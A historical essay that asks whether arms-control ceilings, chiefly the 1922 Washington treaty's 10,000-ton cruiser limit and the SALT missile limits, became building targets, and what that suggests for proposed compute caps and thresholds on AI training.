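# When Arms Treaty Ceilings Became Building Targets, and What That Suggests for Limits on AI

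## How a treaty ceiling can become a building target

Arms control treaties often set a ceiling on the number, weight or size of the weapons that the parties may have. In Washington in February 1922, the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan agreed to build no warship above 10,000 tons except aircraft carriers and capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the most powerful warships of the day). According to the historian Richard Dean Burns in *Arms Control and Disarmament*, admirals then rushed to build cruisers just under that weight. This raises the question of whether the navies would have built much the same ships without the limit.

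People who worked on nuclear arms control later raised a similar doubt about missiles. Scoville (1977), a former CIA official, wrote that agreements had rarely limited nuclear arms and had often fuelled the race in them. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped to found the theory of arms control, complained in the winter of 1985 that the negotiations often seemed to be driving the arms race. The analyst Michael Krepon revisits that complaint in Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013). Neither criticism establishes what effect a ceiling has. A state may build because it wants something to trade away in the talks, because its rival is building, because its shipyards need orders, or because it treats the agreed maximum as a target, and each of these motives can produce the same fleet.

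### What a ceiling counts

Negotiators can limit only what they can count or measure. For ships they chose weight, and they needed an exact rule for it because a large warship weighs far more with full fuel tanks than with empty ones. The treaty, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States* as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), used standard displacement, which it defines as the weight of the ship complete, manned, armed and ready for sea, but without fuel or reserve feed water (the spare water for its boilers). According to Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on warships, no ship was ever in that condition, and the definition was a compromise. American cruisers had to cross an ocean and needed more fuel than Italian ones, so a rule that counted fuel would have left American designers with less weight for guns and armour.

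In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union counted delivery vehicles, meaning long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. Their leaders agreed on an equal limit of 2,400 at Vladivostok in November 1974, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (1979). Satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the warheads inside it, so a missile with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, which are warheads that can each be aimed at a different target) counted as one delivery vehicle, however many warheads it carried.

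Rules for artificial intelligence mostly use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, suppose 10,000 chips each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for 100 days (about 8.6 million seconds). The total is 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 8.6 million, or roughly 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Half as many chips running for twice as long would reach the same total. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide limit on training, treats this total as a key determinant of what a large model can do. But compute is only a proxy for a model's abilities, much as tonnage is only a proxy for a warship's fighting power. Much of the later trouble arises because these measures can differ from what worries the negotiators.

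Burns also distinguishes quantitative limits, which restrict how many weapons or how much total tonnage a state may have, from qualitative limits, which restrict the design of a single weapon, such as its size, gun calibre, explosive yield or range. The Washington treaty put both kinds on capital ships. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons of them in the long run, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, and no new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. For cruisers, the negotiators agreed only on a qualitative limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns for each ship. A navy could have as many cruisers as its legislature would pay for, and navies designed the "treaty cruiser" around those two figures.

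### The headroom ratio

How a ceiling affects a state depends on where the state stands when the ceiling arrives. The headroom ratio puts this in one number:

$$h = \frac{\text{ceiling}}{\text{what the state already has}}$$

Under a hypothetical ceiling of 2,400 missiles, a state with 3,000 has a ceiling-to-stockpile ratio of 0.8 and must scrap 600. A state with exactly 2,400 has a ratio of 1, which amounts to a freeze. A state with 1,500 has a ratio of 1.6 and may add 900 missiles, increasing its stockpile by 60 per cent. The same ceiling can therefore require one signatory to cut its arsenal while allowing another to build for years.

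A ratio of 1 stops growth but not construction, because a state can replace an old weapon with a better one. According to *Arms Policy*, a June 1986 opinion article in the *Los Angeles Times*, the Soviet Union was at the SALT limits on delivery vehicles in the mid-1980s and had dismantled more than 1,200 missiles and launchers while continuing to build newer systems.

The ratio also ignores plans, because it compares the ceiling only with the present force. If the state with 1,500 missiles had already approved a programme for 2,800, its headroom ratio would still be 1.6, but the ceiling would force it to give up 400 planned missiles. An observer who later found it with exactly 2,400 could easily conclude that it had built up to the treaty limit, when the treaty had in fact kept it from building more. This confusion causes most of the difficulty in judging the historical cases, and counting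 weapons before and after the signing cannot resolve it.

### Three responses

States have answered ceilings in three main ways, often in combination.

When a treaty sets a qualitative limit on a type of weapon, states make each weapon as powerful as the limit permits. A navy allowed to build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons could build 7,000-ton ships instead and get more of them for its money. But a 7,000-ton cruiser may have to fight a 10,000-ton one, and no admiral wants to be responsible for ordering the weaker ship, so the largest size the treaty allows becomes the usual size.

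When a treaty limit is higher than a state's current arsenal, the state can build up to the limit. A state with 1,500 missiles under a ceiling of 2,400, for example, can build 900 more. The ceiling can also help generals and admirals argue for the buildup at home, because they can tell the legislature that the country has fewer missiles than the treaty allows.

Competition can also shift, as states move their effort into whatever the agreement leaves unlimited. Schelling's 1985 complaint was largely about this. As Cameron (2020) summarises it in *What History Can Teach*, Washington and Moscow argued over numbers of weapons while the race went on in accuracy, speed of delivery, readiness and warheads per target. Naval powers had behaved in much the same way between the wars. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, writes that all the signatories of the naval agreements pursued advantage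 within the negotiated limits, and that Germany and Japan also cheated. Maurer argues more broadly that states often enter arms control for competitive reasons. On that view, a signatory that exploits every permitted ton is using the treaty as it intended from the start.

### Planning for the worst the rival may do

Headroom matters largely because military planners seldom build only for a rival's present force. Ships and missiles take years to build, so planners have to base today's orders on the force the rival may have in a decade, and the safe course is to assume it will be large.

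In the 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said that a country is secure only if it plans for "a worst plausible case" and can withstand it. A planner who follows this rule can set aside evidence about an adversary's intentions. McNamara believed that the Soviet Union was not seriously seeking the ability to destroy American forces in a first strike, but called the question in a sense irrelevant because the United States would keep its forces strong enough whatever the Soviet intentions were. Five years earlier, in a private conversation reproduced in Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), McNamara had told President Kennedy that the right course was to buy twice the estimated requirement for strategic forces.

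A treaty ceiling gives this habit a precise figure to work with. Suppose that states A and B have 1,500 missiles each under the invented ceiling of 2,400. A's planners do not know whether B will use its headroom. Call the chance that it will *p*, the harm to A of facing 2,400 missiles with 1,500 *L*, and the cost of 900 more missiles *K*. Building is worth it to A whenever

$$pL > K$$

If A's planners judge the harm to be twenty times the cost, any chance above 5 per cent is enough to justify building. B's planners make the same calculation, and A's first order for new missiles raises their estimate of *p*. Both sides may end up with 2,400 although neither wanted more than 1,500 or set out to get ahead. McNamara warned of this kind of effect in 1967, when he said that even "realistically potential actions" on one side would trigger reactions on the other.

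By the same arithmetic, a ceiling can also lead planners to settle for smaller forces. With no treaty, A's planners might have taken 4,000 missiles as their worst plausible case, and the promise of 2,400, if they trust it, lets them plan for less. So a ceiling pushes forces up only when it is well above what each side would otherwise have expected of the other, and it reassures them when it is below what they feared. Which effect a ceiling had in a given year depends on what planners believed, and later force totals are poor evidence of that.

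There is also a serious case that states reacted to each other less closely than this account requires. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, reviewed American nuclear decisions from the late 1960s onward and found no evidence that American restraint had brought Soviet restraint. They cite Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." They also cite a 1995 Pentagon-commissioned study, which concluded that the Soviet build-up in numbers came mainly from the needs of the Soviet arms industry, where managers had to keep production steady. They accept that the two powers did influence each other, and much of their evidence comes from interviews with former American officials, who had reasons to deny that their programmes had provoked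 anyone. The 1995 finding is harder to set aside, because a factory that must keep producing will fill whatever allowance a treaty leaves, regardless of what the rival builds. For the years since the Cold War, the Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022) also concludes that American, Russian and Chinese nuclear developments have largely not been responses to one another's building.

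### Four tests of cause

Reaching a treaty ceiling doesn't by itself show that the ceiling caused a build-up, because planners' fears or factory schedules could have led to the same number of missiles. Four kinds of evidence can help show whether the ceiling was a cause.

If naval staffs wrote that they chose 10,000 tons because the treaty allowed it and rivals would surely build to it, that is direct evidence that the ceiling became a target. Private design papers and cabinet minutes deserve more trust than speeches to a legislature, where officials use whatever argument will win the money. Scoville thought that the most effective way to justify a weapon of doubtful military value had become to call it a bargaining chip, something to trade in negotiations. So an official who defends a missile by citing arms talks may have wanted it for years.

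If designs, budgets or contracts for a weapon the treaty limits predate the negotiations, the ceiling probably recorded an existing intention to build. The dates can mislead, though, because states that expect a treaty may speed up programmes to improve their position, and because negotiators tend to set limits just above what their own services already want, in which case the plan caused the ceiling.

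One way to test whether a ceiling became a target is to look at what happened when it moved or ended. A state that the limit was holding back should build more once the limit is gone, while a state that was building up to the limit should slow down, or at least no longer have a fixed endpoint. In 1986 the Reagan administration gave up its policy of not undercutting the SALT II treaty, and the Congressional Budget Office (1986) compared a future in which both countries kept to SALT-type limits with one in which Soviet forces expanded strongly. It reported great uncertainty about the effects, "if any", of dropping the limits. The opinion article in the *Los Angeles Times* argued more confidently that without the ceilings, the Soviet Union could add new missiles without retiring old ones. Both were forecasts, so the test requires data on the forces that the two countries went on to build.

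States outside the treaty are the nearest thing to a control group. If countries that had signed nothing also built cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, technology or fashion explains the ships better than the treaty does. Such comparisons are seldom clean. Article XV of the Washington treaty barred signatories from building warships over the treaty limits for any other country, so a small navy that ordered its cruisers from a British yard got cruisers within those limits whether or not its country had signed.

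Different features of one weapon can also have different causes. For example, a treaty may have determined a ship's size while domestic politics determined how many the navy ordered.

### Why the question arises for AI

Governments and researchers now discuss limits on AI that take the same form. Some are thresholds, which trigger duties such as reporting when a developer crosses them, and others are caps, which a developer may not cross. As with missiles, it matters where the limit is set relative to existing systems. Heim and Koessler (2024) observed in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the European Union's threshold probably covered several existing models at the time, while the American one probably covered none.

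The best-known target for a cap is superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose enforcing such a ban by capping training compute at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is about a quarter of the compute they estimate was used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, so the headroom ratio for its developer would be about 0.25. They also expect better algorithms to make models trained at the cap more capable each year, which would shift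 competition from compute to algorithms, so they would restrict research too.

A ban on superintelligence itself, by contrast, would set a limit above every system now in use and, on its own, leave everything below that limit lawful. By analogy with the cruisers, companies and governments might treat the limit as a target, each assuming that its rivals will go right up to it. This is an inference from warships and missiles, and there is no evidence yet that AI developers would behave this way. The analogy also has the same weakness as the missile example, since developers already racing toward superintelligence without a cap would not need one to give them a target.

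## The Washington Conference and the 10,000-ton limit, 1921–1922

The Washington limits grew out of a building race that began during the First World War. In 1916 the US Congress authorised ten battleships, six battlecruisers and more than a hundred smaller ships, and by 1919 the navy's senior admirals wanted to double the programme. Japan planned an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain still had by far the most capital ships, 42 in January 1919 against 16 American and 14 Japanese, but it had almost stopped building. The Admiralty forecast that in 1925 Britain would have one capital ship designed since the Battle of Jutland in 1916, while the United States would have twelve and Japan eight (Hall 1982, *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*).

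None of the three governments was keen to pay for the next round of shipbuilding. The British Treasury wanted to cut the naval budget to £60 million, down from £334 million in 1918–19. The Admiralty wanted eight new capital ships for £84 million, as much as the entire navy cost in 1920–21. In March 1921 the government provided £2.5 million for preparatory work on four of them. Lord Lee, the minister for the navy, defended the order partly because it would give Britain something to bargain with in future talks.

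In December 1920, US Senator William Borah proposed that the three powers halve their naval building for five years, and the idea won wide public support. President Warren Harding called the conference largely to take the issue back from Congress. Japan's navy believed it needed 70 per cent of American strength. Even so, a navy ministry paper quoted by Hall treated an agreement as essential, because failure would bring "a naval building competition, far keener than at present".

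### A high ceiling and a low one

The conference might well have produced a ceiling for the navies to build up to, because American admirals proposed one. The General Board, a committee of senior officers that advised the US Secretary of the Navy, drew up its recommendations in the summer of 1921. According to Braisted's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (1991), the Board wanted the three powers to keep completing capital ships until the United States and Britain had 1,000,000 tons each and Japan had 600,000. The United States had about 729,000 tons of completed capital ships, so its headroom ratio would have been about 1.4. As Hall describes the plan, the navies were to reach the agreed ratio by carrying out their existing programmes.

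According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Harding wanted a plan "sufficiently drastic" to prove he was in earnest. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes, with advice from the Assistant Secretary of the Navy and one captain from the Board, prepared a "stop now" plan with about half the tonnage the Board had proposed. The Board protested in vain. Hughes surprised the other delegations with the plan in his opening speech on 12 November 1921. He argued that the powers could not regulate the competition while continuing it, because "one program inevitably leads to another". He offered to scrap fifteen unfinished American capital ships, on which the United States had already spent more than $330 million.

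The table compares the tonnages in Hughes's proposal with the long-run ceilings the powers later agreed to, in thousands of tons. The ratios are calculated from those figures.

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed ships to keep | 501 | 604 | 300 |
| Older ships to scrap | 228 | 411 | 160 |
| New ships to scrap or cancel | 618 | 172 | 289 |
| Treaty ceiling | 525 | 525 | 315 |
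| Ceiling ÷ completed ships | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ceiling ÷ completed and new ships | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The ceilings were well below the completed fleets, and further below what the navies would have had after finishing the ships under construction. Japan's projected total excludes eight more ships that it had planned but not started. Hall concludes that the Washington treaty was therefore a real reduction, and that its capital-ship ceiling then closely determined fleet size. In 1982 he called it the only arms limitation treaty until then to have brought a major cut in deployed weapons.

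Some of that cut would have happened anyway. Britain had already scrapped some of the older ships on its list, and Naval Gazing adds, in the comments under its article on the treaty, that the Royal Navy lacked the men and money to keep all its ships in commission. The American ceiling was slightly above the total tonnage of the ships the United States kept. The unfinished ships are better evidence of a real cut, because American yards had done more than 80 per cent of the work on some of them. But Congress might still have refused to pay for the whole programme.

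### The terms for capital ships and carriers

The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922, and it came into force in August 1923. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States sets each navy's capital-ship total at a whole multiple of 35,000 tons, the most a new ship could displace.

The totals come to fifteen ships of the maximum size for each of the two largest navies, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. The delegates were already thinking in ships of that size. According to *Decline of the Dreadnought* (Gamble, 1993), the French admiral de Bon complained in December 1921 that it was artificial to talk about tonnage when every nation would build the largest ships allowed. He worked out France's claim the same way, as at least ten ships of 35,000 tons each, or 350,000 tons. Hughes appealed over his head to the French premier, Aristide Briand, who accepted half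 that figure.

So at least one delegate had predicted, before anyone signed, that navies would design ships to the limit. But the 35,000-ton limit on capital ships was lower than some designers wanted. Britain's *Hood* displaced 41,200 tons, and Gamble reports that the Royal Navy wanted new ships of 48,000 tons. A navy that built up to the limit would still have smaller ships than it might have had without the treaty.

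The hardest bargaining over individual ships concerned Japan's *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed the battleship as unfinished, but the Japanese delegates replied that it had entered service a few weeks earlier and had been partly paid for by schoolchildren's donations. Japan kept *Mutsu* and gave up an older ship. In return, the United States completed two nearly finished battleships, and Britain was allowed to build two new ones. According to Navy General Board, a modern naval history website, Japan's chief delegate was personally willing to let Britain's two ships be larger, but Hughes held the ships to 35,000 tons.

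The treaty also imposed a building holiday. With a few exceptions, chiefly the two British ships and some French and Italian building from 1927, no power could start a new capital ship until 12 November 1931. After that, a power could replace a ship only once it was twenty years old. The holiday stopped the replacement building that a ceiling alone would have allowed. Admiral David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, preferred slow, continuous replacement and estimated that a ten-year pause followed by a rush of orders would cost about £20 million more. Prime Minister David Lloyd George overruled him.

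Each power had six months to make the ships due for immediate scrapping unusable for war, and eighteen months to sink them or break them up. It could keep one as a target. Navies could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each ship they kept, but the United States, Britain and Japan could not give their ships bigger guns.

Aircraft carriers received a much looser ceiling. Hughes had proposed 80,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 48,000 for Japan. By the end of December the delegates had raised those totals to 135,000 and 81,000, and France and Italy later received 60,000 each. *Washington Conference*, a press report, described the British and American totals as five ships each, and another, *Cruiser Maximum*, has the Japanese admiral asking for three. At the maximum of 27,000 tons for an ordinary carrier, five and three ships come to exactly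 135,000 and 81,000 tons. The delegates had again multiplied the number of ships by the largest permitted size, this time for a type they still regarded as experimental. The totals left room to build, and each navy could convert two capital ships otherwise due for scrapping into carriers of up to 33,000 tons.

### Why cruisers had no total

Hughes had also proposed total tonnage limits for smaller ships, but the treaty included none of them. He would have allowed the United States and Britain 450,000 tons each of cruisers, destroyers and similar surface ships, and Japan 270,000. The separate limits for submarines were 90,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 54,000 for Japan.

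Britain objected first. When its delegates met on 13 November, the day after Hughes's speech, Beatty accepted the ratio for capital ships but not for smaller ships. He argued that Britain needed cruisers and destroyers to protect its colonies and trade, however many its rivals had. Naval Gazing puts the British requirement at 70 cruisers, far more than the United States or Japan wanted to allow.

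The dispute over submarines then made Britain less willing to limit smaller warships. German submarines had brought Britain close to defeat in the war, and its delegation wanted to abolish submarines altogether. France considered them a cheap defence for its long coast and its colonies. Its cabinet eventually refused any limit below 90,000 tons of submarines, the same as Hughes had offered the two largest navies, or below 330,000 tons of other small craft. Gamble quotes Lloyd George's late-November instruction that if France and Italy went on building submarines, Britain "could agree to no limitation upon the smaller vessels" needed to fight them.

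The U.S. Naval Institute's 1927 article *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* argues that the familiar claim that French opposition alone prevented any limit is unfair to France. Gamble's account supports the article, because Hughes's own naval advisers also wanted to keep submarines, and Hughes expected Japan and Italy to resist abolition too. The timing matters more, because Britain had rejected a cruiser total before the submarine dispute came to a head. France therefore cannot bear all the blame for the lack of one.

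Hall adds that most navies had more small ships left over from the war than they could easily man, and that finance ministries and the public cared less about them than about battleships. The delegates could therefore leave small ships out and protect the agreement on capital ships. But the United States had built no cruisers during the war and had few modern ones, so it had the most obvious reason to start building after the conference.

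### Where 10,000 tons and 8 inches came from

The cruiser limits take up two short clauses of the treaty, Article XI for the tonnage and Article XII for the guns.

Hughes's proposal of 12 November 1921 barred guns above 8 inches on new cruisers and destroyers but set no maximum tonnage for cruisers. By the beginning of January 1922, the headlines of *Cruiser Maximum* included both the 8-inch and 10,000-ton limits.

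Naval Gazing traces the limits to Britain's *Hawkins* class. The first of these cruisers, laid down in 1917, displaced 9,750 tons and carried seven 7.5-inch guns, while most cruisers of the time displaced between 3,000 and 5,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. Hall writes that Britain built the *Hawkins* class that large only to outclass other navies' cruisers, and that the United States was preparing to follow with ships of similar size. A passage on British cruiser design quoted in *AHC/WI*, an alternate-history forum discussion, also names the *Hawkins* class as the start of a drift towards 10,000 tons. According to the same passage, the gunnery officer Dreyer preferred the 8-inch gun because he expected battles at extreme range. A forum quotation is weak evidence, but it agrees with Hall that cruisers were getting larger.

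The negotiators set the maximum size for a capital ship below that of the largest one afloat, but they set the maximum for a cruiser just above the largest recent design. Navies could replace a typical 4,000-ton cruiser with a ship two and a half times its size.

The 10,000-ton limit also separated cruisers from capital ships, which helps to explain why it was so high. The treaty defined a new capital ship as any warship other than a carrier that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. Such ships counted against the capital-ship total and fell under the building holiday. Without the limit, a navy could have built small battleships and called them cruisers, but a much lower limit would have made any further ships like the *Hawkins* class capital ships.

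The figure seems to have caused little argument. *Cruiser Maximum* announced it in the headline, but the text covered aircraft carriers, French submarines and the definition of a merchant ship. Hall's account of the conference describes fights over ratios, the holiday and small craft, but none over the 10,000-ton figure. Newspapers and later histories are only indirect evidence of what delegates said in committee, but both suggest that the delegates considered the clause minor compared with the battleships.

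These origins suggest that the treaty did not invent the large cruiser. Britain had doubled the size of its newest cruisers before anyone drafted the clause, and the United States was interested in doing the same. Without a limit, the same rivalry might have pushed cruisers well beyond 10,000 tons. But a few large ships in one navy did not force all five navies to adopt that size as their standard, and the evidence from 1921 is not enough to tell whether they would have done so without the treaty.

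### Tons that did not match

Limits in tons required a common way of weighing ships, which the powers lacked. The treaty used standard displacement, which leaves out fuel and reserve feed water, for future ships, but let each navy keep its existing national figures for ships already completed. Britain's figures were in an older measure called legend tons. According to Braisted, British delegates disclosed in 1927 that their capital ships came to about 604,000 standard tons, against the 580,450 tons in the treaty's list. The real ratio between Britain, the United States and Japan was therefore closer to 6:5:3 than to the intended 5:5:3.

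Fuel did not count towards the limit on new ships, so a designer could give a ship a longer range without the extra fuel adding to its official tonnage. Tonnage also did not measure how modern a ship was, and Hughes had at first allowed Britain more tonnage partly because the American ships were newer.

Governments also interpreted the rules in their own favour. When the US Navy converted two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, it could not keep them to 33,000 tons. Naval Gazing explains that the navy claimed the 3,000-ton allowance for extra protection and still listed them at 33,000 tons, although they displaced 36,000.

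The treaty provided for no inspections. It required each power to tell the others the displacement and main dimensions of every new capital ship and carrier, but not those of cruisers it built for its own navy.

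## Cruisers designed to the limit, 1922–1930

By the end of 1924 Britain, Japan and France had each begun a cruiser of 10,000 tons with guns of about 8 inches. Italy followed in February 1925 and the United States in October 1926. The first three navies started work little more than a year after the treaty took effect, and a warship takes many months to design, so their staffs must have settled on the maximum size very soon after the conference.

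Congress caused the American delay. In April 1923 the General Board complained that the country had "sunk to a poor second" at sea and recommended building up to treaty standards quickly, above all in cruisers. According to *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933* (Price, 1989), Congress authorised no heavy cruisers until Japan had laid down six and Britain five. It approved eight in 1924 but was slow to vote the money. The First Lord of the Admiralty, Britain's navy minister, told the Commons that Congress had paid for only two (Hansard, 1925). In February 1927 the British Empire had 11 cruisers of all kinds under construction, Japan six and the United States two (Hansard, 1927). After a naval conference at Geneva failed that summer, the General Board asked for twenty-five of the largest cruisers. Congress authorised fifteen in February 1929.

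The table shows the number of cruisers with guns of about 8 inches. The American figure for 1930 comes from Hansard (1930) and the last column from Hansard (1937). The other figures are counts of the ships each navy had laid down.

| Navy | Built or building, July 1930 | Of these, nominally 10,000 tons | Built or building, February 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Japan | 12 | 8 | 12 |
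| United States | 10 (five more funded) | 10 | 18 |
| France | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Italy | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 49 | 43 | 59 |

How many cruisers each navy built depended on money and politics. Britain had begun all fifteen of its ships by 1928 and then stopped. According to Hansard (1929), the government had already dropped a 10,000-ton cruiser from the 1927 programme while it still hoped for an international agreement, and had dropped an 8,000-ton one to save money.

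The ships varied much less in size. Of the 49 cruisers, 43 were nominally as large as the treaty allowed. The exceptions were four Japanese ships begun between 1922 and 1924 and two British ships, *York* and *Exeter*, which each carried six guns and displaced about 8,400 tons. Large cruisers also crowded out smaller ones in the British programme. Hansard (1930) records that, as of July 1930, the British Empire had laid down no cruiser with guns of 6.1 inches or less since 1918.

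### The first classes compared

The next table lists each navy's first full-size treaty cruisers as built. Published displacements for some of these ships differ by a few hundred tons, and the speeds are design speeds.

| Class | Declared tons | Actual standard tons | Main guns | Speed (knots) | Belt armour (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| County, first group (Britain) | 10,000 | about 9,800 | eight 8-inch | 31.5 | 1-inch side plating, thicker beside the magazines |
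| *Pensacola* (United States) | 10,000 | about 9,100 | ten 8-inch | 32.5 | 2.5 to 4 |
| *Myōkō* (Japan) | 10,000 | about 11,000 | ten 7.9-inch | 35.5 | 4 |
| *Trento* (Italy) | 10,000 | about 10,300 | eight 8-inch | 35 | 2.8 |
| *Duquesne* (France) | 10,000 | about 10,000 | eight 8-inch | 34 | none, about 1 inch around the magazines |

Every class had at least eight heavy guns and could exceed 31 knots, but none had a belt that would reliably stop the others' shells. By Hall's figures, an 8-inch gun fired a 250-pound shell more than 14 miles, while the 6-inch gun that most cruisers had carried until then fired a shell of about 100 pounds about ten miles. Britain accepted the lowest speed and put what armour the weight limit allowed around the magazines, where a hit could blow up the ship. France and Italy gave their ships thin sides to make them faster. *Myōkō* was the best armed and fastest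 of the five and had as thick a belt as any, but it was about a tenth over the limit.

The designers of all five classes started from 10,000 tons and worked out what would fit, rather than sizing the ship for a particular task. StMU Research Scholars' *More With Less* (2024), an article by a history student, sums up this pattern by calling the ceiling a floor. That goes too far, because *Pensacola* came out 900 tons under the limit and Britain chose to build *York* and *Exeter* smaller.

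### The *Pensacola*'s weight budget

A designer working to the treaty had to satisfy one sum:

$$\text{hull} + \text{machinery} + \text{guns} + \text{armour} + \text{equipment} \le 10{,}000 \text{ tons}$$

Fuel does not appear because standard displacement excludes it. The hull takes the largest share, and a designer can save only so much weight on it before the ship becomes weak or unsteady. So most of the trade-offs are between machinery, guns and armour.

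In the US Navy, independent bureaus had to bargain over how to divide a cruiser's tonnage. The Bureau of Ordnance designed the guns, the Bureau of Engineering the power plant, and the Bureau of Construction and Repair the hull and its armour. According to Price, any bureau that changed its plans forced the others to change theirs, the General Board was the only coordinator, and tonnage was the one figure on which nobody could compromise.

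The Board also wanted every cruiser to have a range of at least 10,000 nautical miles. Its main war plan was for a campaign against Japan, and Article XIX of the Washington treaty stopped the United States from developing new bases in the western Pacific. Long range required a large hull, even though the treaty didn't count fuel toward a ship's tonnage. The ban on new bases therefore gave American designers a reason to use all the tonnage that the cruiser clause allowed.

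Shipscribe's *Photo #: S-584-190* reproduces "Sketch A", a drawing dated 16 November 1923 that shows how much the navy first hoped to fit within the limit. The ship was 620 feet long, with twelve 8-inch guns and a speed of 34 knots. Its only armour was light plating on the conning tower, the protected post from which officers steer in battle, but it still proved too heavy and too expensive. The *Pensacola* as built was 585 feet long, with ten guns, a speed of 32.5 knots and an armour belt up to 4 inches thick.

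A rough calculation gives an idea of what the lost speed was worth. The power that a ship needs rises approximately with the cube of its speed. *Pensacola* reached 32.5 knots on 107,000 horsepower, so 34 knots would have taken

$$107{,}000 \times \left(\frac{34}{32.5}\right)^3 \approx 122{,}500 \text{ horsepower}$$

If machinery weighs 45 pounds per horsepower, a reasonable assumption for the period, the extra 15,500 horsepower requires about 310 tons of machinery. Steel plate weighs about 41 pounds per square foot for each inch of thickness, so one inch of deck armour over an area 300 feet by 60 feet, enough to cover most of the machinery and magazines, weighs about 330 tons. By making the ship a knot and a half slower, the designers saved enough weight for nearly an inch of deck armour.

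They could also have thickened the belt. On the same figures, a belt 300 feet long and 13 feet high on both sides weighs about 140 tons per inch of thickness. But Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, chief of the Bureau of Ordnance, thought side armour was a poor use of weight against 8-inch guns. In remarks that StMU Research Scholars quotes, he estimated that another inch on the side would add only 1,500 to 2,000 yards of protection. He preferred to keep the deck armour as it was and take weight from the sides, leaving enough armour over the magazines to stop destroyers' 5- and 6-inch shells at close range.

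The finished ship, *Pensacola*, followed much the same logic. According to the warship reference site Navypedia, its armour protected the machinery and magazines from destroyers' guns at medium range but could not keep out 8-inch shells at any range. It would therefore have to hit first against another treaty cruiser. It was meant to fight light cruisers from so far away that their 6-inch guns would do little harm.

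The builders then found that the ship weighed only about 9,100 tons. Designers could only estimate a ship's weight before it floated, and each bureau had good reason to leave a margin because exceeding the limit would have broken a treaty. On the rough figures above, the unused 900 tons would have allowed another inch of armor on the deck and four more inches on the belt. The navy found out too late to change the next six ships, the *Northampton* class, which had nine guns and also weighed about 9,000 tons.

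Later American designers used the spare weight for protection. The *New Orleans* class, begun in 1930, weighed about 10,000 tons and had a 5-inch armor belt. Its turret faces had up to 8 inches of armor, compared with 2.5 inches on *Pensacola*.

The treaty's terms help explain that choice. They capped guns at 8 inches, so designers could not fit larger ones. Extra speed was expensive, and the ships were already fast. Every rival navy was launching cruisers with 8-inch guns, so armour that stopped only destroyer shells looked less and less adequate. A navy also gained nothing by building a ship under the limit, because the treaty did not cap total cruiser tonnage. The United States could not save 900 tons on one ship and use them on another.

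### Ships over the limit

Japan and Italy built cruisers that exceeded the limit. Padre Steve (2009), in *The Treaty Cruisers*, a blog review of the type, counts only one Japanese class that complied with the treaty, the six-gun *Kako* or *Furutaka* class, whose ships weighed more than 8,000 tons.

Even those ships were heavier than Japan admitted. The First Lord described them as 7,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, and Charles Ammon, an MP, asked whether Britain might save money by keeping its own cruisers to that size (Hansard, 1926). Price gives their weight as 9,000 tons, so Ammon's suggestion relied on a figure 2,000 tons too low.

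The smaller Japanese class broke no rule at either weight, which suggests that poor estimates, as well as deliberate concealment, contributed to *Myōkō*'s excess weight. Italy's *Zara* class, begun in 1929, is harder to excuse. Wikipedia's *Zara-class cruiser* gives a standard displacement of 11,326 to 11,712 tons, 13 to 17 per cent over the limit, and a belt of 5.9 inches. The Italian navy had wanted a well-armoured cruiser with eight guns and a speed of 32 knots, which did not fit within 10,000 tons.

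Without inspections, other governments had little chance of proving any of this. A foreign attaché could photograph a ship's guns and estimate its length in harbour, but could work out its weight only from the volume of water the hull displaced.

The Italian cruiser *Bolzano*, begun in 1930, shows how hard it would be to tell from a ship's dimensions whether it exceeded the 10,000-ton treaty limit. An American recognition sheet from the Division of Naval Intelligence (1943) gives it a waterline length of 637.5 feet, a beam of 67 feet 7 inches and a maximum draught of 20 feet 9 inches. A box of those dimensions holds about 894,000 cubic feet. A fast, narrow hull might fill between 45 and 55 per cent of the box, and a ton of seawater takes up 35 cubic feet, so the ship would weigh somewhere between 11,500 and 14,000 tons when deeply loaded. Subtracting perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 tons of fuel and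 feed water gives a standard displacement between 8,500 and 12,000 tons. A ship within the limit and one 1,000 tons over it would both fall easily within that range. *Bolzano* was nearer to 11,000 tons than 10,000, but the American sheet still listed the treaty figure in June 1943, when the two countries were at war.

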